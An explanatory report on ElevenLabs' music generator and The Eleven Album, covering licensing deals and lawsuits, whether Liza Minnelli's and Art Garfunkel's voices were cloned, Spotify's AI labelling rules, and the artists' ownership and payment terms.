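A licence pays musicians for the use of existing work, but they may still lose future work to the resulting model. Composers of production music are the most exposed. If Music Business Worldwide is right, the first model was trained on their tracks, and it can now supply the same clients with cheap background music. In a message to its songwriters, which Billboard obtained, Kobalt described the planned product as an "AI-driven production music library" for studios, brands and creators, and said it was "not meant to replace traditional uses" of their songs. That assurance would offer more comfort to pop songwriters than to people who write music for advertisements.

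A composer who opts out keeps a track out of the training set, but clients can still use the model instead of hiring that composer. If enough others agree to have their music used, refusing does little except lose the composer a royalty. Composers as a group can end up worse off even if each of them really consents.

How much work musicians will lose is uncertain. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper on Spotify and AI, predicted that by late 2025 small AI companies would be able to replace independent musicians with fully generated music. The paper objects mainly to training without consent, but the prediction would be just as worrying if every company had a licence. The prediction covers only what these companies would be able to do, not how many clients will switch.

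The product has changed since the songwriters were asked to opt in. Kobalt had described a tool for commercial background music, but in April 2026 Billboard reported that the relaunched ElevenMusic app was aimed at ordinary fans. It was unclear whether the change would affect the payment formula. A songwriter who agreed to the first product might not have agreed to the second, so consent is most meaningful when the licence limits what the developer can build.

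### How Suno and Udio got their licences

Suno and Udio, the best-known rival generators, launched without licences from the major labels. In 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued both, alleging that they had trained their models on stolen work. ElevenLabs says it obtained licences before it released a music generator to the public. If that is accurate, the difference matters because rights holders who are asked in advance can refuse, while those who discover the copying later can only seek money or changes to the product.

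| | Eleven Music | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public models | Licensed music, according to ElevenLabs | Labels alleged unlicensed copying | Labels alleged unlicensed copying |
| Lawsuits by major labels | None reported | Warner settled in 2025; Universal and Sony still suing in September 2026 | Universal and Warner settled in 2025 |
| Major-label licences | Universal, for a separate platform | Warner | Universal and Warner |
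| Other licences | Kobalt, Merlin, SourceAudio, Believe | BMG, Believe | Merlin |

The settlements have reduced the differences between the three companies. As part of its deal with Warner, Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow*. Warner's artists and songwriters will share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal* describes the two companies' plan for a paid platform where fans could generate music based on recordings by Universal's artists. Merlin licensed its members' recordings to Udio in January 2026, the month the album was released. RouteNote reported at the time that Sony was the only major label without a Udio licence.

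Suno's new v6 models also show how hard it is to define a fully licensed model. Axios reported that Suno incorporated "technical and preference learnings" from its earlier models, which Universal and Sony say were trained illegally. So v6 may have benefited from their recordings even if it never processed them. The same question would arise for Eleven Music if ElevenLabs had carried anything over from its 2024 model.

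Suno has licences with some rights holders, but others have still sued it. The publisher Round Hill sued in August 2026, and the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians filed a class action in early September, accusing Suno of exploiting artists' identities without consent. Suno said the claims had no merit. A licence for compositions and recordings doesn't necessarily cover the use of an artist's identity.

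### The Universal agreement

ElevenLabs' multi-year agreement with Universal Music Group, announced on 10 September 2026, covers licensing and product development. Its first product will be a platform where fans can remix, mash up and reinterpret songs by participating artists. ElevenLabs also promises "personalized vocal experiences" but doesn't explain what they are. The two companies plan to develop AI audio tools for artists and songwriters.

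ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) reported that the platform would use only music by artists who opt in. Tate's *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs* (2026) also described it as relying on artists who want to participate. The companies have promised fair compensation but have not explained how artists join, whether songwriters and performers must both agree, or how either will be paid. They have also not said whether Kobalt's right to match better terms extends to this deal.

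The platform will be separate from ElevenMusic and from the company's music API for developers. The announcement gives no reason, but the products have different purposes. Eleven Music makes new songs that paying customers can use commercially, and its rules forbid prompts that name an artist or song. A remix platform has to let fans choose a particular artist's song. Keeping it separate would let Universal limit what fans do with its recordings and keep its catalogue out of the generator's general training data. Mulliner says ElevenMusic already blocks downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs, which is a similar limit on remixes.

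Mulliner announced Music v2.5 the day after the Universal deal and said the two were separate. The deal is therefore not evidence that ElevenLabs licensed the music used to train v2.5, let alone the music used to train the version that the artists probably used eight months earlier. The remix platform had no name or release date when the companies announced it, and they do not appear to have launched it by early December 2026.

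## Liza Minnelli's voice over an AI arrangement

Much of the press coverage of the album was about Minnelli's track, "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This", and whether the voice on it was hers. It probably was. Her written statement that she would not let ElevenLabs clone her voice is harder to explain, because the company had put that voice on its marketplace ten weeks earlier.

### The recording and the memoir

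The backing is AI-generated electronic dance music. The Independent's *Liza Minnelli clarifies how much AI was used in her new song* calls it, more specifically, dance and deep house, a style with a steady beat, warm chords and a lot of repetition. Minnelli, who was 79, doesn't sing on it. She speaks and shouts a few lines, repeating the title and the phrase "All eyes on you" and ending with "All eyes on me", according to eWeek. Some reports missed this, including DNA Magazine's *The Internet Asked If Liza Minnelli’s New EDM Track Was A Deepfake*, which said "that is really her singing".

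The song's title has several spellings. Mashable used "Til", while Minnelli wrote "Kids Wait Till You Hear This", without a comma. American Songwriter's *Liza Minnelli Uses AI To Release Her First New Song* also used "Till" but added a comma. Minnelli's memoir is titled *Kids, Wait Till You Hear This!*, with a comma and an exclamation mark.

Minnelli called the track "a tease for my book", and it came out seven weeks before the memoir, which Bookreporter's *Kids, Wait Till You Hear This!* dates to 10 March 2026. Michael Feinstein, who is also on the album, worked on the book with her. Publishers Weekly's *Kids, Wait till You Hear This! My Memoir* lists it as "told to" him and describes Minnelli narrating her life story to him. AARP's *11 Fascinating Things We Learned From Liza Minnelli’s Stunningly Candid New Memoir* calls him a co-writer and also names Josh Getlin and Heidi Evans as writers.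 None of this shows that Feinstein worked on her track.

It isn't clear who wrote the prompts for the arrangement, chose a result and placed Minnelli's lines over it. ElevenLabs' press release names Feinstein's musical partner on his track but no writer or producer for Minnelli's, and the company's album page has no production credits. Minnelli wrote that "we used AI arrangements" and mentioned "my partners", without saying who they were. The Daily Beast took "we" to mean ElevenLabs. If that's right, the company's staff may have made the backing, which would be hard to reconcile with its statement that each contributor "produced" an original track. But "we" could just as easily mean Minnelli and her team.

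Headlines described the track as her first new song, or first new music, in 13 years. Coleman (2026), in *Liza Minnelli defends AI use on first new song in 13 years*, counts from "A Love Letter from the Times", which she recorded in 2013 for the television series *Smash*. The count leaves out a spoken introduction she recorded for Nicolas King's 2021 album *Act One*. This is slightly inconsistent, since she also only speaks on the new track, although an introduction to someone else's album is not a single. Her last full album, *Confessions*, came out in 2010.

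Minnelli called the track her "first EDM single since The Pet Shop Boys era". In 1989 she made a dance-pop album, *Results*, with that British duo, and its biggest hit was a version of Stephen Sondheim's "Losing My Mind". Her post about the new track uses the phrase "losing my mind" at the start, perhaps as a reference to the song.

### How a real voice fits over an AI backing

In an AI arrangement, the model generates only the backing. If the producer simply recorded Minnelli and mixed her lines over the backing, her voice never passed through Eleven Music.

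Spoken phrases are easy to fit into deep house. At the genre's usual tempo of around 120 beats per minute, "All eyes on you" fits into one two-second bar. A producer could record the phrase once and paste it in wherever there is room, so a minute of speech would be plenty for a whole track. Minnelli also wouldn't have had to match the key of the backing, as a singer would.

With a voice clone, the producer would instead have typed the words into a text-to-speech tool and placed the audio in the same gaps. The two versions could sound very similar, especially with short shouted phrases over a loud beat, so the evidence has to come from people who know which method the producer used.

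### The evidence that the voice is hers

Minnelli's own statement is the main evidence that the vocals are hers. On 21 January, the day of the release, she wrote on Facebook that the track used "AI arrangements. Not AI vocals", and that "The shout outs are all mine!" The Independent dates the post to Thursday, 22 January, but Coleman dates it to Wednesday, and she wrote in it that the single had come out "today".

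Two other reports match her account. eWeek, citing an outlet it doesn't name, wrote that Minnelli's representative said the track uses her actual voice. BroadwayWorld referred on release day to "authentic vocals by Minnelli", without giving a source. All three accounts probably come from Minnelli and the people around her, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Coleman contacted ElevenLabs and Minnelli's representative, but neither replied immediately.

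It was plausible that Minnelli's voice on the album was a clone. ElevenLabs is best known for synthetic voices, and Consequence reported soundalikes on some of the album's tracks. Minnelli also had an obvious motive to deny using a clone once people had started complaining.

Even so, her account is more likely than not to be true. It is specific, and anyone who worked on the track could contradict it. ElevenLabs also had little to gain from presenting a clone as a recording, because it sells licensed clones and a convincing one of Minnelli would have been good advertising. She was also evidently able to record speech at around this time. Bookreporter lists an audiobook of the memoir read by Minnelli, and Publishers Weekly gives the printed book's length as 448 pages, so the audiobook would have taken much more work than a few shouted lines.

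Minnelli didn't say in her statement when she recorded the lines. They could be older recordings, although the title phrase suggests that she made them with the book in mind. She also didn't mention ordinary studio processing, such as changing the timing or tone of a recording, which many producers would do without considering the result an AI vocal.

A technical test might help show whether the vocal is an AI clone. Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs told NBC News that each AI-cloned voice carries a "sonic fingerprint", a sound frequency that serves as a digital watermark identifying the voice as the company's. Someone with access to the vocal stem could look for it. Testing the finished mix would be less useful because the AI-generated backing might carry its own mark. If the mark survives mixing, its absence would be evidence against an ElevenLabs clone, but it wouldn't rule out a clone made with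 another company's software. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Mashable raised a different doubt, writing that it was "not clear how much involvement she had with the actual production" and that she had largely withdrawn from public life in recent years while dealing with health problems. In her post, Minnelli explained where the voice came from but said almost nothing about who made the musical decisions. Her account is compatible with Mashable's doubt, since she could have briefly recorded her vocals and left the rest to other people, or she could have chosen the backing herself and asked for repeated changes.

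### Her listing on the Iconic Marketplace

In the same Facebook post, Minnelli wrote that she would not allow "this great company" to "create, clone or copy" her voice. Yet when ElevenLabs launched the Iconic Marketplace on 11 November 2025, it named her among the figures "available" there, and named her again in its launch post, misspelling her name as "Liza Minelli". The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* reported that the two had agreed to let ElevenLabs clone their voices. Of the 28 people on the launch list, four were alive: Caine, Minnelli, Art Garfunkel and the athlete Al Joyner.

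Most reporters did not point out the contradiction. The Independent quoted Minnelli's refusal and, later in the same article, said she was part of the marketplace.

Minnelli may have been talking only about this song. Her next sentence begins "On this dance track" and explains that the arrangements were AI and the vocals weren't. She was answering people who thought the track used a clone of her voice, so her refusal may have been a loosely worded way of telling them it didn't.

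Alternatively, she may have meant copying without her consent. Marketplace rules require the rights holder to approve each project, so she could list her voice and still refuse to let ElevenLabs use it however the company liked. That position would be coherent and resembles her statement in the press release that the project respects "the artist's choices", but her post didn't mention permission.

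There may also have been no clone of her voice. According to The A.V. Club, ElevenLabs replicates a voice only after contacting the rights holder and agreeing a licence. If nobody had licensed Minnelli's voice by January, ElevenLabs might have had only her name on a list. Her sentence would then be true about the past, though she wrote it as a refusal, and agreeing to the listing would still have meant being open to a clone later. ElevenLabs has not said whether it ever built one.

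The post and the listing may instead have been uncoordinated. An agent could have arranged the listing, and a publicist could have helped with the post. ElevenLabs quoted Caine at length in its November press release but did not quote Minnelli, though this is weak evidence because Caine was the main subject of the announcement.

The record suggests that Minnelli does not object to voice cloning on principle. In 2024 she welcomed the AI version of Judy Garland's voice, saying the family believed that it would "bring new fans to Mama" (ElevenLabs, *Listen to your favorite books and articles voiced by Judy Garland*). At the time, people could use that voice only for private listening, but by November 2025 it was on the commercial marketplace as well. Minnelli might reasonably want different rules for herself than for someone who can no longer record, but that would be a narrower objection than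 one to voice cloning in general.

The song-only reading fits best, mainly because of the sentence that follows the refusal. The consent reading is compatible with it, and she may have meant both. Either way, her words were broader than the facts supported, and a fan who read only the post would not have learned that ElevenLabs had advertised her voice for licensing.

Minnelli is no longer on the marketplace. The Swedish version of ElevenLabs' voice list, *Licensiera legendariska röster*, did not include her on 24 October 2026. A month later, she was also missing from the English version, *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, which had 39 voices, including Hasbro characters such as Mr. Potato Head. The German version, *Text to Speech mit bekannten Stimmen, offiziell lizenziert*, still didn't include her on 5 December.

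ElevenLabs gives no reason for removing Minnelli's voice on any of the three pages, and the date of removal is unknown. Thirteen of the original 28 names have gone, including Mark Twain, Amelia Earhart, Alan Turing, Burt Reynolds and all eight athletes, among them Babe Ruth and Rocky Marciano. So many departures are at least as consistent with expired agreements or a general tidying of the catalogue as with Minnelli changing her mind after the backlash. Garland, Garfunkel and Caine remain, and Feinstein, who wasn't on the launch list, has been added.

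Nor is there any other sign of a quarrel. ElevenLabs still showed Minnelli among the artists on its album page in June 2026.

### The backlash and the reviews

DNA Magazine reported that some listeners suspected the whole song was a deepfake. News outlets may have encouraged the idea. The Star's *Liza Minnelli defends use of AI on first new song* (2026) opened by describing her decision to use "an AI voice-cloning company" on the song, which is a fair description of ElevenLabs but could mislead readers into thinking her voice on the track was cloned. Far Out's *Liza Minnelli’s first music in 13 years is an AI dance track* called the song "made entirely by AI" but described Minnelli's own spoken lines in the next paragraph.

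Minnelli blamed "a few trolls" who "didn't bother to read the truth". She told her followers, nearly 400,000 of them on Facebook by Coleman's account, to "shake your pretty buns to the music". Soap Central's *The shout outs are all mine* reported mixed reactions from fans. The size of the backlash is hard to judge because nobody seems to have measured it. Soap Central also misquoted Minnelli, changing "happy as a clam, laughing like hell" to "so happy that I'm giggling uncontrollably".

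Minnelli's answer counters the charge that the voice was fake, but not the objection to AI arrangements themselves, since she openly says she used them. A dance producer who might otherwise have made the backing track loses the same work whether the vocals are Minnelli's or a clone's.

In a statement for the company's press release, Minnelli explained why she worked with ElevenLabs. She had watched her parents "create wonderful dreams that were owned by other people", and she believed that ElevenLabs let anyone be "a creator and owner". Her parents, Judy Garland and the director Vincente Minnelli, made their best-known films for MGM, which owned the films. Her reason is understandable, though how much of an AI-generated backing anyone can own is a separate legal question.

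Few critics reviewed the song as music. Mashable's reviewer called it "an obnoxiously generic EDM song" and had expected something closer to a Broadway show tune. The reviewer thought the producers had tried to imitate "Barbra Streisand", a 2010 dance hit by the American-Canadian duo Duck Sauce, and failed badly. The comparison makes sense, since the hook of that record is a voice speaking Streisand's name over a disco loop, although Minnelli supplies her own hook and Streisand doesn't perform on the Duck Sauce record.

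Mashable also wrote that the track sounds "absolutely nothing" like Minnelli's body of work, overlooking *Results*. The reviewer, who admitted to finding AI music "quite soulless", knew how the track had been made, so the review doesn't show whether an unsuspecting listener would have noticed the use of AI. DNA Magazine was much friendlier, declaring its love for "a legend who embraces the future". It also described Minnelli as "back on the charts", without naming a chart.

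Robson (2026), in *Liza Minnelli at 80*, reported that Minnelli had discussed her memoir on *Good Morning America* in March, in the week of her eightieth birthday. She doesn't appear to have said anything more in public about the song, who produced it or why her voice is no longer in the marketplace.

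## How Art Garfunkel and the other artists made their tracks

Minnelli said that her voice was real and her backing was AI. Nobody else on the album was as specific in the statements ElevenLabs published, though the songwriter Emily Falvey came close. For most of the other tracks, the evidence is a sentence or two from the artist or a reviewer's description of the sound, and for several there is neither.

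Consequence, summarising a Billboard report, said the tracks ranged from fully generated songs, some with authorised soundalikes, to human vocals over AI backing. It didn't say which tracks were which, and it called the nature of Minnelli's and Garfunkel's vocals "unclear". ElevenLabs said some artists generated music to write over, while others tried new genres or sped up their production. These purposes don't show how much of each track was generated, because a producer working quickly in a new genre could have generated all of a track or very little of it.

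A recording can involve a lot of human work even if a model generated every sound in it. One person might type "sad piano ballad" and keep the first result, while another might write three verses, regenerate the chorus thirty times and cut the bridge.

| Artist | Title | Human part | AI part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liza Minnelli | "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" | Spoken vocals, by her account | Dance arrangement | The Daily Beast |
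| Art Garfunkel | "Authorship" | Text from his memoir; voice uncertain | Piano, possibly also the voice | The Daily Beast, eWeek |
| Emily Falvey | Not found | Song written over the backing; probably the vocal | Tropical house backing | ElevenLabs |
| Michael Feinstein, with Bobby Day | Not found | Direction and final choices; vocals unknown | Options for a dance track; extent unknown | ElevenLabs |
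| KondZilla | "She got that fire" | Adapting Brazilian funk to trap and R&B; vocals unknown | Extent unknown | ElevenLabs, Mashable |
| Demitri Lerios | Not found | Unknown | Some or all of an instrumental | Mashable |
| Kai | "Uno, Dos, Tres" | Unknown | Unknown | Mashable |
| Angelbaby | Not found | Unknown | Unknown | ElevenLabs, which lists only the act |
| King Willonius, Patrick Patrikios, IAMSU!, Sunsetto, Chris Lyons | Not found | Not found | Not found | ElevenLabs, which lists only the acts |

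No artist quoted in the press release describes an entirely AI-generated track. Billboard reported that the album had some. If so, they are probably among the tracks whose methods are unknown, and Garfunkel's could be one of them.

### Garfunkel's "Authorship"

eWeek describes "Authorship" as a spoken-word piece with gentle piano and the sound of falling rain. The Daily Beast says the words are excerpts from Garfunkel's memoir, *What Is It All but Luminous*, and the piano is AI-generated. The passage is reportedly about his father. The rain could also be AI-generated, since ElevenLabs sells a sound-effects generator, or it could be an ordinary recording.

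The text is Garfunkel's own. It comes from the memoir he published in 2017, five years before ElevenLabs was founded, so the model can't have written it. It is much harder to judge whether the voice is also his.

In the press release, Garfunkel compared AI to microphones and multitrack recording, and said that "my voice plus the technology simply opens another door". This leaves unclear whether he performed the piece or licensed a clone of his voice. The comparison suggests that he performed it, since microphones and multitrack tape both capture a performance, but he might also call a licensed clone "my voice", and ElevenLabs markets its clones in similar terms.

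However, a post about the album on Art Garfunkel's official website, signed "Team", says that the project emphasises authenticity "even though the final recordings are computationally generated". Taken literally, that includes the vocals. The post also says that the artists "and their representatives" worked with ElevenLabs to develop the pieces, and it doesn't mention Garfunkel recording anything.

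The post describes the whole album, though, and that description is wrong if Minnelli told the truth about her vocals. Whoever wrote it may have been paraphrasing ElevenLabs' publicity without knowing how "Authorship" in particular was made. The post would be stronger evidence if it said that a model had generated Garfunkel's reading.

There are other reasons to suspect a clone. Billboard reported imitations of famous voices, and Minnelli's denial leaves Garfunkel and Feinstein as the most obvious candidates. ElevenLabs had already advertised Garfunkel's voice on its marketplace in November 2025, and its software is best at reading prose aloud. Someone could have used it to narrate a page of the memoir within minutes, without bringing an 84-year-old singer into a studio.

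On the other hand, reading a page aloud is not much work for a person either, and Garfunkel had been recording recently enough to release an album with his son in 2024. The producers could also have used an existing recording of him reading the book. No one seems to have vouched for Garfunkel's voice, but he wasn't answering public accusations, as Minnelli was when her representative vouched for hers.

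A voice clone is therefore more plausible for Garfunkel than for Minnelli, but the evidence doesn't settle whether his track uses one. Close listening may not help much. Quiet piano makes flaws in a voice easier to hear, but the steady hiss of rain spans a wide range of frequencies and could mask the faint ones.

### Falvey, KondZilla and Feinstein

Falvey said in her statement to ElevenLabs that generating a tropical house track to write over let her "engage in a familiar process in an entirely new way". Songwriters call the familiar process toplining. A producer sends an instrumental to the songwriter, who plays it repeatedly, improvises melodies that fit the chords, adds words to the best ones and records a vocal. Tropical house, a relaxed style of dance music that often uses marimba or steel drum sounds, suits this method because its chords usually repeat.

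Eleven Music took the producer's place, while Falvey would still have written the melody and lyrics. She presumably sang the track too, since she is a singer who often works in electronic music, though she mentioned only writing. The track is probably the album's clearest case of human authorship over an AI arrangement.

KondZilla's account is less clear about who did what. According to the statement, he "experimented with Brazilian funk elements" and adapted them for an English-language trap and R&B track. Brazilian funk grew out of parties in Rio de Janeiro's favelas and has little to do with American funk. It has a fast, syncopated drum pattern, often with chanted vocals, whereas trap is usually slower and sparser, with deep bass and rattling hi-hats. KondZilla may have asked for certain rhythms in a prompt, or added Brazilian percussion to the stems afterwards. He doesn't say how he did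 it or who the vocalist is.

He ended by saying he was excited to create "a full Brazilian funk track with our identity" "as the technology evolves". This suggests that the model couldn't yet make one to his standard, although he may have wanted a song in English to reach a wider audience. Models tend to be weaker in styles that are rare in their training data, and ElevenLabs has not disclosed how much Brazilian funk it used to train Eleven Music.

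Feinstein made his track with his music partner Bobby Day (not the singer of the 1958 hit "Rockin' Robin", who died in 1990). Feinstein said the result "sounds like a traditional dance track" and they found it "much more exciting that way". He described the division of labour in general terms: "AI may offer infinite options. Creators have to make the final choices." They probably generated several versions and chose among them, but he doesn't say how many, or whether he sang or played on the track.

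Feinstein also cited George Gershwin, who "was always interested in technology". The comparison has some basis, since Gershwin recorded piano rolls, the punched paper strips that let a player piano perform without a pianist. But a roll reproduces notes that a musician chose, while Eleven Music generates the notes itself. Feinstein's role sounds closer to that of a record producer who chooses which of several takes to release, which is creative work that few people would call songwriting.

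### Lerios, King Willonius and the other musicians

Demitri Lerios contributed an instrumental. Mashable wrote that anyone who heard it in a film score would "likely have no idea" that AI had helped to make it. AI may be easy to miss in score music because film and television composers already rely heavily on sampled strings and software instruments, so audiences are used to simulated orchestras. An instrumental also has no singer or lyrics that could reveal the use of AI. Lerios may have done anything from writing the themes to editing a generated piece, and as a working composer he had the skills for either.

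King Willonius, a comedian and vocalist, wrote the lyrics for his 2024 hit "BBL Drizzy" and used the music generator Udio to produce the recording, including the vocals. If he made his track for The Eleven Album the same way, Billboard might well have counted it as entirely AI-generated, even though he wrote the words. But he could have performed it himself.

ElevenLabs' press release lists past credits for Patrikios, IAMSU!, Sunsetto and Lyons, but doesn't give their track titles or explain how they made the tracks. All four produce music, and any of them could have rebuilt a generated track from its stems until little of the original was left, or released it almost unchanged.

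### The people behind Kai and Angelbaby

Earlier reports describe human songwriters behind Kai and Angelbaby, although ElevenLabs called the two characters "AI music artists", which suggests that software had always made their music. Both come from Hume, a Los Angeles company that David Beiner and Jay Stolar founded to create virtual musicians. Stolar has written and produced for Selena Gomez and Demi Lovato, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hatsune Miku is playing Coachella, but she's not human* (2024). In *Anime DJ kai.wav Drops Official Rework*, Volpe calls Stolar "the real songwriter behind kai.wav" (Kai's full name), but gives his first name as James. The anime DJ's first official single was a dance version of "I Need a Dollar", made with its original singer, Aloe Blacc.

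Fast Company Middle East's *CAA is betting that this rapping metaverse rabbit is the future* describes how Hume developed Angelbaby. Stolar wrote a backstory about a rabbit from the year 3045 who has fled a regime that censors art and has lost the love of his life. Stolar and a team of eight then spent five days writing songs for the character. Each morning began with a note from "Angelbaby" about what he wanted them to work on. In September 2021 Hume bought the rabbit's image from Fluf World, a collection of 10,000 digital rabbits, and its artists later animated him in 3D for a show at Art Basel in Miami. By 2023 the core team had three songwriters and two producers.

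Nothing in that account involves AI composition. Angelbaby was a cartoon character with a human band, much like Gorillaz, so "virtual artist", the term on ElevenLabs' album page, fits him better than "AI music artist". But the account is about three years older than the album, and Hume could have changed its methods since. Stolar may have worked on "Uno, Dos, Tres" or on Angelbaby's track, but ElevenLabs doesn't credit him or Hume for either.

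Virtual performers are also older than AI-generated songs. Hatsune Miku, a character from the Japanese company Crypton Future Media, began in 2007 as singing software, and the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 100,000 songs have used her voice. A user enters lyrics and a melody, and the program sings them. Minnelli's track reverses these roles, with a human voice over music that a model composed.

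### What reviewers thought of the album

Mashable reviewed the album the day it came out. Apart from Minnelli's song, it singled out "Uno, Dos, Tres" and "She got that fire" as "painfully derivative", a problem it called common in AI music. Lerios's instrumental was the main exception. The reviewer concluded that the album felt "more like an advertisement for Eleven Music than genuine musical expression", and that this undercut whatever artistic value it was aiming for.

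The charge that the album is advertising fairly describes why it exists. ElevenLabs' press release moves directly from the artists' statements to the marketplace and a list of the generator's features. That doesn't necessarily make the music worse, since people have written good songs for advertisements. The complaint that the songs are derivative is more serious. It is one reviewer's judgment, and Mashable doesn't name the songs that the two tracks resemble, but KondZilla's hope of later making a track "with our identity" suggests that he also felt something was missing.

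In a statement written before any reviews appeared and quoted by Mashable, ElevenLabs said each track "blends their signature sound with the capabilities of Eleven Music" and shows new possibilities "without compromising human artistry". The phrase "signature sound" fits three of the artists' tracks awkwardly. Minnelli is famous for show tunes and Feinstein for the Great American Songbook, but both released dance tracks. KondZilla moved from Brazilian funk to trap. ElevenLabs' other claim, that the album let artists "explore unfamiliar sounds", describes these three much better.

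Feinstein argued that people who see AI as a threat overlook what it can achieve when a person gives it "art direction and guidance", and NBC News presented his statement as an answer to critics. On this view, a derivative song is mostly the fault of the person who directed it, because a better musician would have asked for something else or rejected the result. Lerios's track gives this argument some support.

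The argument depends on the model producing good options. A generator learns from existing recordings and tends to reproduce what is common in them, so a hundred versions of a dance track may all be conventional in slightly different ways. A musician can choose the best one and still have an ordinary track. Feinstein was happy with a traditional sound, so his track doesn't test this.

The filmmaker Justine Bateman compared AI output to a dish moulded from other chefs' meals and asked whether the person who served it had cooked. The answer depends on the track. Falvey wrote a song, and the AI backing doesn't change that. Bateman has a much stronger case against someone who only typed a prompt and picked a result. The album probably contains both kinds of track, and they are hard to tell apart because ElevenLabs described every track as a blend.

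Roahn Hylton, executive producer of the second volume, told Music Business Worldwide that "real artists made these songs, and real singers performed the vocals". ElevenLabs gave no such assurance for the first volume. Hylton may have been contrasting the two volumes, or he may have learned from the suspicion Minnelli faced.

### Whether listeners can recognise AI music

In late 2025, DW reported on a study by the streaming service Deezer and the research company Ipsos in which 97% of respondents could not tell fully AI-generated tracks from human-made ones.

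Respondents heard three tracks and judged each one. Someone guessing at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time. If the 97% includes everyone who made at least one mistake, only 3% got all three right, which is well below chance. That suggests people tended to misjudge at least one of the tracks, for example because an AI song sounded especially human. It doesn't mean that 97% of people can't tell AI songs from human ones in general. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes its own system for labelling AI music.

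The study also covered only fully generated tracks, and much of *The Eleven Album* seems to combine human and AI work. Listeners to Falvey's song would have to notice that a person wrote the tune while a model made the drums. For "Authorship", they would have to tell a famous man's real speech from a good copy, which some fans might do better than the respondents did with unfamiliar music. Generators have improved since the study, so their newest output is probably harder to recognise.

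Software can detect fully generated songs better than listeners can. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* reported that such tracks made up more than half of Deezer's daily uploads in June 2026, close to 90,000 a day, by Deezer's count. In July the RIAA and the IFPI, the US and international trade bodies for record companies, proposed separate voluntary tags for "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" recordings. Falvey's song would presumably be tagged "AI-assisted". Feinstein's could get either tag, depending on whether choosing among a model's options counts as making the music.

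### Spotify's rules on AI personas

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced that it would put an "AI Persona" badge on some artist profiles from mid-September. It was responding to listeners who disliked finding out that a seemingly human artist was AI-generated. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) gives the example of the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose creators distributed AI-generated photographs of its imaginary members.

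An artist can accept the badge voluntarily. Otherwise, Spotify's reviewers can apply one that reads "Likely AI Persona", starting with profiles above a certain audience size. The artist can appeal, but Spotify makes the final decision. Spotify leaves a badged artist's music out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations unless a listener has shown deliberate interest, such as by following the artist.

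Kai and Angelbaby probably fall outside Spotify's definition of an AI persona. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* limits the term to an artist with an "AI-generated photorealistic human-like identity" that could lead listeners to think the artist is a real person. Kai is an anime drawing, and Angelbaby is a leopard-print rabbit. Hume's designers also seem to have made much of the artwork themselves. Under the published wording, Spotify should not impose the badge on either, and both should remain eligible for recommendations.

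They could still choose to accept it. Spotify's advice to artists is looser than its definition. It suggests disclosure for anyone whose identity on the service "isn't based on a real person". Hume would lose recommendations by disclosing this, so they have little reason to volunteer it.

In April 2026, Spotify introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge for authentic artists and excluded profiles that primarily represent AI-generated or AI-persona artists. Wieduwilt (2026), in *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists*, pointed out that Angelbaby, with about 488,000 monthly listeners, got the badge anyway. He called this a breach of Spotify's own rule and contrasted Angelbaby with ai.mogen, an authorised clone of the singer Imogen Heap's voice, which had no badge.

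The inconsistency is smaller than it looks. Spotify also verified Gorillaz and other acts that hide their faces, and Angelbaby belongs with them if humans still write his songs. The comparison with ai.mogen is also weak. Wieduwilt counts 8,529 monthly listeners for it, below Spotify's 10,000 threshold for reviewing profiles, so its size may have kept it out. ElevenLabs' own description of Angelbaby as an AI music artist is stronger evidence for Wieduwilt's complaint. If that description was accurate by 2026, Spotify's reviewers either missed it or interpreted "primarily" generously.

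A listener could not learn from either badge who is speaking on "Authorship". Garfunkel is a real person, so his profile could qualify for verification even if a model generated every word of the track. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required anyone who deploys an AI system to label deepfakes. The European Commission says these include audio that mimics a real artist's voice, but the album came out more than six months before the requirement began. Spotify began showing AI Credits, which cover how a song was made, in April 2026. They are voluntary and come through an artist's label or distributor, so Garfunkel's team could use them to state whether the voice is a recording or a clone.

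## Who owns the tracks and who earns from them

The artists on the album "retain full ownership of their work", according to the press release ElevenLabs issued on 21 January 2026. They released the tracks through their own streaming channels so that all streaming revenue would go to them, and the company promised them "full authorship and commercial rights". These terms are close to what an ordinary customer gets on a paid plan, and they don't settle whether anyone holds the copyright in the AI-generated parts.

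Weatherbed reported that the revenue promise covered 100 percent of any streaming revenue. ElevenLabs left the promise out of the announcement on its website, where only Minnelli's quotation mentions ownership. That was probably an editing choice, since the company's press release that day included the promise.

In the promise, "their work" could mean the finished track or only the artist's contribution to it. Kai and Angelbaby came from the company Hume, and KondZilla is a company as well as a producer, so the money from those tracks presumably goes to whoever controls the accounts. "Streaming revenue" doesn't include other income, such as a fee for using a song in an advertisement. If ElevenLabs had an exclusive partnership with Spotify, as Consequence reported, any payment under that deal would also be separate from royalties.

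### Fees and contracts

ElevenLabs has not published its contracts with the artists. It hasn't disclosed whether it paid them to take part, who covered the cost of recording and mixing, or how long it can use their names and songs in its marketing. It is also not known whether the artists had to promote the album. Several of them were also joining the Iconic Marketplace, and the two arrangements could have been part of one deal.

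The filmmaker Justine Bateman assumes that ElevenLabs paid the artists to take part. She told Mashable that when people join AI projects, the first question to ask is "how much money did they pay them?" In her view, nobody "legitimate in the business" works with technology companies for free. She thinks the companies pay well because a famous partner makes them look legitimate to the public.

She was describing such partnerships in general and offered no evidence about this one. No payment to any of the thirteen acts for taking part has been documented. Still, her suspicion is reasonable for the best-known names, because companies normally pay celebrities to endorse their products and ElevenLabs could easily afford it. The company could also have denied paying fees, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

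Some of the artists had other reasons to take part. Minnelli had a memoir to sell. A less famous songwriter might have wanted the publicity of appearing beside her and Art Garfunkel. Chris Lyons works for an investor in ElevenLabs, so he had an interest in the company's success even without a fee.

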